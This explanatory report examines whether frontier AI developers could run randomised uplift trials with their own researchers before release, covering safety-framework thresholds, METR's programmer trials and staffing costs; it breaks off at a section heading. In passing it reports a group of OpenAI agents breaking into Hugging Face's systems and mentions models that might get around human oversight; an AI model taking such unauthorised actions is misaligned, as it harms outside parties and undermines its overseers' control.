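# Can AI developers run uplift trials with their own researchers before releasing a model?

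## What is an uplift trial, and why run one before release?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI system changes what people can achieve. Experimenters randomly assign people, or pieces of work, to two groups, one with the AI system and one without. The difference between the groups' results estimates what the system adds. Medical researchers test drugs in much the same way, through randomised controlled trials. Researchers have used the method to study AI's effect on programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff, and on people attempting tasks relevant to biological threats.

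The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published safety rules that treat a large speed-up of AI research as a danger sign. Their own researchers' work would speed up first, so a trial with those researchers seems like the obvious way to find out whether a new model causes a speed-up that large.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "human uplift study" for research that measures how access to AI changes human performance compared with what would have happened otherwise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that the UK's AI Safety Institute linked the word to bad actors and real-world harm, while OpenAI, when it used the word at all, meant the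 change from one model version to the next. Here uplift means the change in what people achieve when they have a given AI system, compared with a stated alternative. The change can be zero or negative, and Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some studies found no increase.

### One researcher and one experiment

Suppose Ana works at an AI company and wants to know whether a new way of cleaning training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. Writing the code takes her four days, the training run takes three days on the company's chips, and the analysis takes another three, so the experiment takes ten days. With a new AI model to help, the code takes one day and the analysis two. The training run still takes three, so the experiment takes six days.

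In a real case, nobody can observe both numbers, because a researcher who has done the experiment once knows the answer and would be quicker the second time, with or without AI. Statisticians write Y(1) for the result with the treatment, here AI, and Y(0) for the result without it. The effect on Ana's experiment is Y(0) − Y(1), or four days saved.

Randomisation gets around this by estimating the average effect across many experiments instead of the effect on a single one. Suppose the company collects a few hundred planned experiments from many researchers and tosses a coin for each. If the coin lands heads, the researcher may use the new model. If it lands tails, the experiment joins the control arm, the part of the trial that does not get the AI system under test. Because assignment is random, hard experiments and gifted researchers are split roughly equally between the arms, and the difference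 between the two averages estimates the average of Y(0) − Y(1).

Without the coin, Ana would choose which experiments to do with AI. She might use it for the routine ones and keep the puzzling ones for herself, and then the experiments done with AI would look quick even if the AI had contributed nothing. This bias is called a selection effect, and it arises because the work that enters one group differs from the work that stays out. The coin doesn't remove every problem, and Kelly and colleagues list some that are specific to AI, such as people in the control arm using a model anyway and models changing during the study.

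The example so far shows only a speed gain, the same work done in less time. Ana could also take the full ten days and use the AI to test five cleaning methods instead of one, or to notice that her first idea was poor and replace it. That would be a value gain, meaning more valuable work in the same time. If the experimenters fix the tasks and time them, they measure speed but miss most of the value. They can measure value by fixing the time and having experts judge the results, but they then depend on the judges, and the worth of a research result may not be clear for months. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI tools can change the nature of the task itself, and that it is tempting to measure speed because it is easy to count.

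### Time saved, researcher uplift and the pace of progress

A good deal of confusion about AI and research comes from sliding between three quantities. They can differ a lot, even for Ana.

The simplest measure of uplift is time saved on a task. Her coding time fell from four days to one, a fourfold speedup. But coding was only part of the job, and the whole experiment went from ten days to six, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

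Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output when computing power is held fixed. Suppose a researcher, Ana, could finish six experiments in sixty working days without AI. With AI, each experiment takes her six days instead of ten, so she could finish ten in the same time if the company gives her ten training runs. Each run takes three days on the chips, so ten runs need thirty days of chip time, up from eighteen for six. If her share of the chips stays at eighteen days, she still gets only six runs, however fast she codes. AI then saves her 24 working days, and her researcher uplift depends on how she uses them. She might choose and prepare her six experiments much better, or she might find that she has few good ideas to work on.

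The pace of AI progress is how fast a company's models improve, and it depends on computing power as well as researchers' work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, illustrates the difference this makes. In its example, computing power grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). If AI help doubled only the progress in algorithms, they would become nine times as efficient while computing power still grew threefold. The result would be a 27-fold scaleup (9 × 3), equal to a year and a half of ordinary progress. Anthropic notes in a footnote that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress."

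The company clarified this because readers had interpreted its earlier wording in two ways. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its public change log that this could have meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and that it chose the first meaning for version 3.1.

### What the safety frameworks ask for

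A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and ties safeguards to those thresholds. The ability to do AI research is included because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks might emerge faster than the company's oversight can handle.

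OpenAI sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. The step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 is an example of a generational improvement. OpenAI must have strong security controls at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

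Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, again has two routes. Either its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or the pace of AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". For the second route, Anthropic looks for an observed or expected rate of progress that is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the change.

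The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar pair of levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.

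| Threshold | Whose work it describes | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Researchers working with AI | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, by capability | AI working alone | Human research scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical, by pace | The company as a whole | Five times the pace of 2024 |
| Anthropic, substitution | AI working alone | All of its research scientists and engineers |
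| Anthropic, acceleration | The company as a whole | Twice the pace without significant AI contributions |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI working alone | Any Google team that works on improving AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The company as a whole | The historical pace |

Only OpenAI's High threshold is directly about people working with AI, and it is the one an uplift trial could come closest to settling. The fit is still imperfect because the threshold, read literally, compares an AI system with a human assistant, so a faithful trial would need a group of researchers who each get a capable engineer for the duration. The thresholds that concern a whole company's pace cover people, AI systems and computing power together, so a trial supplies only one input, and someone still has to estimate how much researcher uplift changes that pace. For thresholds about AI working alone, a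 test in which the model does the work by itself is more suitable.

OpenAI's pace-based threshold is also weak because it registers a speed-up only after it has happened. OpenAI itself calls it a "lagging indicator". A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months would allow about three years of progress before the threshold took effect. That is correct if "several" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old pace is 35 months of progress. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators. Anthropic's threshold can take effect sooner because the company also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, though it needs evidence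 for that expectation. A trial could in principle give early warning under either rule, because researcher uplift should rise before the company's models start improving faster.

Developers need better evidence than they have had. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". On 9 November, in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing the next day that the company had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of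 progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. An uplift trial can inform the first kind of claim because it measures an existing model, but a forecast about the next model needs a further step.

OpenAI's thresholds may also change. The wording quoted above is from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. In August 2026, after a group of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress.

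It is hard to tell whether developers have already run such trials in private. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and only one worked at an AI company, although the interviewers had repeatedly approached others. The people behind three of the 16 studies discussed did not expect to publish them, because of security or commercial secrecy.

### Compared with what?

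In a company where everyone already works with AI, having the control arm work without it is only one of several options, and the choice determines what the trial measures.

Ana's experiment takes six days with the new model. If it would take ten days with no AI, eight with the tools she had in 2024, and seven with the last model the company released, then the uplift is about 1.7, 1.3 or 1.2, depending on the comparison. All three figures are correct, but a headline that gives one without its comparison is close to meaningless.

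A control arm with no AI measures AI's full contribution to a researcher's work. It is the closest match to Anthropic's baseline, the rate of progress without significant AI contributions. It is also the most artificial option, because nobody at a frontier company would now choose to work without AI, and a researcher who suddenly has to may be slower than she was before AI tools existed.

OpenAI's High threshold seems to call for a comparison with the tools of 2024, but a researcher's "2024 baseline" could mean several things. Researchers in 2024 already had chatbots and coding assistants, so the baseline presumably includes them. They also had 2024's codebase, colleagues and chips, which no trial can bring back, though the company can run its own old models again if it has kept them. OpenAI was more explicit about biological weapons. For these, the High threshold in its framework compares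 a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Kelly and colleagues find that this kind of precision is rare, and that many capability thresholds do not make clear whether the human baseline has AI help.

A trial that uses the previous model as the control measures what the new release adds. This is the easiest comparison to run, because the control group carries on working as usual, and it suits a decision about a single model. But small gains compound across releases. If each of five successive models made Ana's work 7/6 times as fast as the last, no single trial would measure an uplift above 1.2, yet the five together would have more than doubled her speed. A developer that compared each model only with the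 one before it could therefore pass a fixed threshold without any single trial showing it. The developer could multiply the results together, but that assumes the people and tasks stayed comparable from trial to trial, which is a strong assumption when the work itself is changing.

Experimenters have to maintain their chosen comparison throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues list control conditions among the main difficulties their interviewees described, because AI tools have spread into ordinary work software and the baseline keeps changing.

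### Before which release?

"Release" usually means the day the public gets a model, but the developer's staff may have been using it for some time by then. Such use by staff, usually before the public has access, is called internal deployment. It matters more than public release for the risk that AI speeds up AI research, because the researchers whose work would speed up are on the developer's staff.

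Safety practice developed largely around the public release date. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another said that only some outside tests, those on cyber-offence, scheming and the model's awareness of its situation, had come before broad internal deployment. The field is already familiar with the idea of earlier testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares developers' policies and includes schedules for testing during training as well as before and after deployment.

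Legal duties do not push developers towards trials with their own researchers. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, but its accompanying Code of Practice lists human uplift studies as only one of several suitable methods, along with benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so a developer can follow the Code without running one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and California's frontier AI law, covers models the company has deployed externally and only those internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. The framework places self-improvement under "loss of control", with levels that describe what a model can do by itself, although its section on biological and chemical weapons does cover the help a model gives to people.

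AI companies have been giving more attention to the risks that models pose before release. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for legislation that would have companies assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

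An uplift trial therefore has two possible deadlines: public release and broad internal deployment. A trial that finishes before public release can inform the decision to sell the model. But if staff have had the model all along, the research speed-up has already begun, and creating a control arm means taking away a tool people use daily. A trial that finishes before broad internal deployment avoids both problems, but it has less time and must follow the restrictions that now apply to untested models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended many uses of its frontier models inside its own research clusters and allowed them back one by one. It also required extra monitoring whenever its unreleased model Astra worked with tools, as a model would for researchers in the AI arm of a trial.

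Anthropic has made the gap formal, at least as an experiment. A Russian news report, The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, describes a rule under which nobody may use a new frontier model for research on more powerful models during the first 14 days after its training. Safety research is exempt. The two weeks would suit a trial, since almost no one doing the relevant work would have the model yet. But the rule forbids giving the model to a random half of those researchers, unless the company counts the trial as safety research.

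## What have randomised trials of AI and expert work found?

No frontier AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of its own researchers doing AI research. The closest is a one-day experiment in which Anthropic's staff programmed robot dogs. The best other evidence comes from experiments with scientists in other fields and from two trials with open-source programmers, whose work, like AI research, involves a lot of code.

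### Eight Anthropic employees and two robot dogs

For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic recruited eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots. It randomly assigned four to a team that could use its AI model, Claude, and four to a team that could not. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team wrote, and finally with no human steering.

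The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, which can be done in many ways, some of them described wrongly online. The team without Claude believed a false claim online and gave up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

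The team without Claude was faster at some steps, including writing the program to steer the robot. But the Claude team's program gave the operator live video from the robot, while the other team had to steer by occasional still images. If only time were measured, that step would count as a loss for AI, even though the Claude team arguably made the better program.

The twofold difference is weak evidence of Claude's effect. Anthropic randomly assigned people, but it measured results by team, and each arm had only one team. The difference could be due to Claude or to which people were on each team, and no statistical method can separate the two. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was tiny. It also notes that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it probably disoriented them more than it would have people new to AI.

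The participants were also beginners at the task. People in a trial of AI research would be working in their own speciality, where METR's first trial with programmers suggests that AI helps less.

### METR's first trial: 16 programmers and 246 tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

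Each programmer listed real tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use generative AI on that task. When it was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. After finishing the work, they submitted it for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how much time they had spent.

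The trial randomised tasks rather than people, so every programmer worked under both conditions and a few unusually fast programmers could not distort the comparison much. Listing the tasks before the coin toss also avoided a problem with some earlier studies, which counted lines of code or submitted changes and, by Becker and colleagues' account, found increases of 14% to 51%. Such counts can rise without any more work getting done, since AI may write wordier code and programmers may divide one change into several. Other trials timed people on set exercises. In one, programmers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster, but AI models' training data probably includes many similar servers.

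The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 2% to 39% longer.

A plain comparison of the averages would have given a slowdown of 34%. By chance, the coin had put slightly harder tasks in the AI arm: the programmers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. To adjust for difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

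log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β measures the effect of allowing AI on tasks with the same forecast time. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. The trial's estimate of e^β was 1.19, which means tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the forecasts could not bias the estimate.

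The slowdown persisted when Becker and colleagues made the obvious checks. It was 25% when they measured time by the length of screen recordings and 24% when they used reported times for the same tasks. They found three uses of AI in 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Among programmers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the result and found evidence for five. The programmers overestimated AI, so they may have used it where it did not help. They knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needs to know about them isn't written down. The AI was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and when they could use AI they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.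 The evidence for all five causes comes from small subsets of the data, and the team calls it speculative. Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed, though the evidence is mixed.

Some of these causes would also apply inside a frontier company, where researchers presumably know their own code well and rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. But AI researchers also write new code for a single experiment and then discard it, which is closer to the small, new projects where Becker and colleagues think AI could help a lot. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. The tasks also took only two hours on average and left out design discussions, reviewing other people's code, waiting a week for a training run, and deciding which experiment should get the chips. The models date from early 2025, and the team warned at the time that better ones might soon speed up the same people on the same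 projects.

### What the programmers believed

Before the work, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning and asked them to predict the result. On average, the economics experts predicted a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts a cut of 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier AI companies, and a developer that has no trial relies on the judgement of people like them.

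For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, the programmers remembered about 80 minutes with AI, and the trial measured 119.

The evidence that participants badly misjudged how much AI had helped them is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is only 2%, so the true effect could be close to zero. But a 20% saving is far outside the interval, and the experts' predictions are even further outside it.

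The participants misjudged AI's overall effect on how long tasks took, but their forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some sense of where AI would be useful, because the tasks on which they expected the largest savings showed no slowdown.

It's not clear why, but people may confuse ease with speed. Some programmers said work with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Like Ana, the programmers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could only guess whether it had made them faster.

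Surveys of AI users therefore need careful reading. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The first trial was under way in March 2025, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the survey asked different people and asked about value instead of time. However, METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier gap in mind. If that is right, the answers depend partly on what respondents have read about AI and productivity.

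Staff at frontier AI developers report much larger gains. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data, considered the polls very weak evidence.

However, subtracting the early 2025 gap from the result of a late 2026 survey would be wrong, because the error may have shrunk or grown as the tools improved and people got far more practice with them. Measuring it again requires another trial, which METR has tried to run.

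### METR's second trial and the missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a larger version of the trial with newer tools. METR (2026) describes this trial and explains why METR distrusts the results. Ten programmers returned from the first trial, and 47 joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. They contributed more than 800 tasks. As before, the programmers chose their own tasks and METR randomised each one, but it now paid them $50 an hour.

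| Group | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes (102 to 139) |
| Second trial, 10 returning | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes (62 to 109) |
| Second trial, 47 new | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes (85 to 109) |

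The swing from +19% to −18% suggests that AI may have gone from hindering programmers to helping them within a year, but both intervals for the second trial include zero, and the ten programmers who returned were not a random sample of the original 16. The new programmers' estimated gain is the smaller of the two, which is puzzling because some of them worked on the kind of young project where Becker and colleagues expected larger gains. With intervals this wide, the difference could be noise.

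METR's main worry was that some programmers and tasks were missing from its trial. By late 2025, many programmers had adopted agents, AI tools that carry out a whole piece of work with little supervision. More of them than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so they refused to join or dropped out. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

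Trials underestimate how useful AI is when participants hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer, Ben, has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, or 20 hours in all. With AI, six of them would still take 1.8 hours each, but the other four would take only half an hour each because AI does nearly all the work. He would finish all ten in 12.8 hours, a saving of 36%. But Ben doesn't want a coin toss to force him to do those four by hand, so he submits only the other six. Even with a fair coin, the trial's estimate will tend towards a saving of 10%, which is accurate for those six tasks but too low for his work as a whole.

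The same effect occurs when the programmers who gain most from AI refuse to join, because the trial then measures the gains of those who gain less. In both cases the selection happens before random assignment, so randomisation can't correct for it.

The size of the error depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of all work that stays out of the trial, measured in the hours it would take without AI. Let D_in be the average change in time for the work that enters, and D_out the average change for the work that stays out. The change for all the work is then:

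D = (1 − p)·D_in + p·D_out

A trial estimates only D_in. If a fifth of the work stayed out and AI would have halved the time it took, the −4% for new programmers implies that D is 0.8 × (−4%) + 0.2 × (−50%), or about −13%. If AI would have cut the time for that missing fifth by 80%, D is about −19%. The trial's data don't directly measure p or D_out. The 30% to 50% figure is not an estimate of p, because it is the share of programmers who held back at least some tasks, and p is a share of work. METR thinks that the selection affects only a minority of programmers and tasks, which would limit the error.

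The argument also assumes that AI would have helped more with the missing work than with the rest. This assumption is based on programmers' expectations, which the first trial showed can be badly wrong. People may also refuse to work without AI because doing so is tedious, even if it isn't much slower. But although the programmers in the first trial misjudged how much AI would help overall, they could tell roughly which tasks it would help with most, and the argument depends only on that ranking. So METR seems right to treat its estimates as probably too low. It believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason people and tasks were missing, and that the lower pay probably contributed.

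Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining control tasks would be the quick ones, and AI would again look less useful than it was. If they abandoned tasks for unrelated reasons, such as losing interest in a feature, the results could overstate or understate AI's usefulness. This was a minor problem in the first trial, in which Becker and colleagues counted 13 tasks that programmers failed to get to, seven without AI and six with it.

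Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent, works on something unrelated for the 50 minutes the agent needs, and then accepts the result. The task took an hour but only ten minutes of her attention. Reporting an hour would hide most of the gain, while reporting ten minutes would leave out any distraction from switching between jobs. If the unrelated work is a control task, the two arms are also no longer separate. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once, whose work AI has probably changed most.

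Finally, tasks were not always comparable between the two arms. Some programmers said that the quality of their code differed, or that they did different amounts of documentation and testing. Others had begun to choose different kinds of work that suited AI. The trial compared times and could not value either change. METR considered these problems, the unfinished tasks and the difficulty of recording time less serious than the missing people and tasks.

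METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. It relied on conversations with participants for the direction of the change, although it had previously shown how unreliable such impressions can be. METR acknowledges this problem with the very high speedups that some programmers claim. It has since been working on changes to the trial's design.

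The second trial has a more direct lesson for frontier companies than the first. METR says the trial probably lacks data on the most active AI adopters, who may be the people of most interest. Frontier researchers are likely to resemble those missing programmers more than the ones who stayed in the trial. In Project Fetch, some participants who worked without Claude for just a few hours felt that their own coding had grown rusty.

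### Trials with scientists

Programming is only part of research, so trials with working scientists might be more informative. The most relevant is a randomised experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) presents the first stage, a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. According to a recruitment notice from MIT, where the study is based, half of the participants are offered two months of free access and the others receive compensation for taking part. They range from third-year doctoral students to full professors. The experiment was still running in late May 2026, and Anthropic does not seem to have published results since.

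The survey shows why the experiment is necessary. About 20% of respondents used a coding agent more than once a week. Over the previous six months, those users had posted around 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and had started around 10% more empirical projects. They had not submitted noticeably more papers to journals. The agents may help with early drafts but not with the final polish, or the papers may not have had time to reach a journal. But ambitious researchers may have been the first to try the tools, and they would have written more papers anyway. Anthropic warns against reading the differences as effects of AI.

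The experiment can deal with that objection because it offers access at random. It also follows people through their real projects and looks at what they produce, and Anthropic plans to assess the content of the work as well as the quantity. That would bring it closer than either METR trial to measuring a value gain. However, two months is short for research, and the experiment compares people who are offered Claude Code with people who are not. Participants in the control arm can presumably buy the tool themselves, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

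Even a clear result would leave much uncertain about frontier AI research. Most of the social scientists did not already use coding agents routinely, so the experiment largely measures the effect of first getting them, whereas frontier researchers have had them for some time. Social scientists analysing a dataset also rarely have to wait for thousands of chips, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far a shortage of computing power would limit the gains.

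A far larger experiment has reported results, though it tested a much smaller intervention. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took about 31,000 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the first half of 2024. They randomly chose half of the preprints and emailed their authors a link to AI-written feedback, which included a critique, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors got no email. The researchers then counted how many revised versions appeared within a month.

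The feedback raised the number of revisions by 12.55%. Because few authors revise a preprint in any given month, this comes to only 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The figure includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. Some authors may have revised just because the email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues doubt that reminders explain the whole effect, since authors who received feedback also used slightly more AI in their later writing, but the trial had no group that got an email without feedback.

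A revision is a weak sign of better research, because an author might have fixed a flawed argument or only changed the title. Wang and colleagues compared the versions in an analysis they describe as exploratory. They found little difference between the groups in surface edits and some signs of more substantive changes among authors who had received feedback.

The effect was clearest among authors early in their careers, those with few widely cited papers, and those outside English-speaking countries, with increases of roughly 19% to 20% in each group. For established authors and those in English-speaking countries, the estimates were small and indistinguishable from zero. Splitting a sample this way can exaggerate differences, because one estimate may fall just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and another just outside it. But the pattern fits earlier studies reported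 by Becker and colleagues, in which AI tended to help less experienced workers most. Frontier researchers are mostly experienced, and they have expert colleagues to criticise their drafts, so an emailed critique from a 2024 model would probably have added little.

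## Who could take part, and what would it cost?

An ideal trial would recruit the developer's own research staff, since the safety frameworks are about their work. The leading developers do not appear to publish how many researchers they employ, so outsiders have to guess from total headcount.

### The size of the pool

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *From AI layoffs to hiring frenzy*. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's headcount as 2,000, from data collected in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns that staff counts for both companies are published only sporadically, so any current number is an estimate.

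Many of these employees do no research. A newsletter's count of job adverts, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put about 40% of the openings at OpenAI and Anthropic in sales and related work, and 36% of Google DeepMind's in research. Vacancies are at best a rough guide to current staff, since they reflect where a company is growing. "Researcher" can also be defined broadly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use AI, uses the word for everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Estimates made from outside a company can also be badly wrong. Schons and colleagues' method for identifying machine-learning researchers from LinkedIn profiles found only nine at Anthropic, a total they call implausibly low.

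If 15% to 35% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees did research, the company would have had roughly 700 to 1,600 researchers. Those percentages are guesses, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

Researchers are not interchangeable, though. Someone who works on training data can't simply take over an experiment on how to make chips communicate faster. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers spread evenly over ten specialities. A trial that needed 40 people from one speciality would take 40 of its 100 researchers. The median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110, which is more than the whole speciality. Mixing specialities solves the shortage but makes the tasks harder to compare.

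Entry requirements would shrink the pool of participants further. For their first trial, Becker and colleagues asked for programmers who had actively maintained their project for at least six months and had a list of fairly independent tasks that would each take between a few minutes and a few days. A researcher halfway through a single two-month project would not have such a list.

### Wages, chips and trial staff

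A four-week trial with 40 researchers, half using the new model and half using no AI, would take 160 researcher-weeks.

Pay at frontier companies is very high, and most of it comes as shares. Antena 3's *Ce salarii au angajații OpenAI*, a Romanian news report, cites US visa filings that list base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for an AI researcher at OpenAI, and a Wall Street Journal figure of about $1.5 million in shares for the average employee. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from the British subsidiary's accounts that its 110 staff cost £258 million that year, including £168 million in share awards. These averages include staff who do no research, and some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year (Fortune, 2025).

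A round figure of $2 million a year therefore seems fair. That is about $38,500 a week, or $960 an hour, more than six times the $150 that METR paid the programmers in its first trial. METR's rate would hardly tempt these people, so a company would have to rely on goodwill or managers' instructions.

At that rate, the 40 participants earn about $6.2 million over the four weeks, which the company would pay them anyway. If they carry on with their own projects, as METR's programmers did, their wages are not an extra cost, and adding them to the value of lost output would double-count. If the company gives them artificial tasks, it loses all 160 person-weeks of useful work, in both arms.

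Much the same goes for computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests AI systems' research judgement against human experts', prices an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.50. At that price, Ana's three-day training run would cost $11,520 on 64 chips and $180,000 on 1,000. The company had already planned the run, so it pays extra only if both arms do the same experiment and it has to pay for that experiment twice.

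The AI arm also uses chips to run the model. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. At $600 a day, 20 people would use $240,000 of AI over 20 working days, though a few heavy users could push the total far higher.

Any chips that the control arm leaves free can be used for other work. In August, OpenAI restricted its unreleased Astra model to high-security research environments, and within a week the chips allocated to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently found other work to run, but nobody knows whether it was as valuable.

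Running the trial takes staff time, which is easy to overlook. Twelve of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had subject experts on the research team, and eight had social scientists. In a trial of secret AI research, the experts would have to be the company's own researchers. Five people working for three months on design, supervision and judging would spend 65 person-weeks of skilled work, which could easily exceed what the control arm loses.

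### What the control arm gives up

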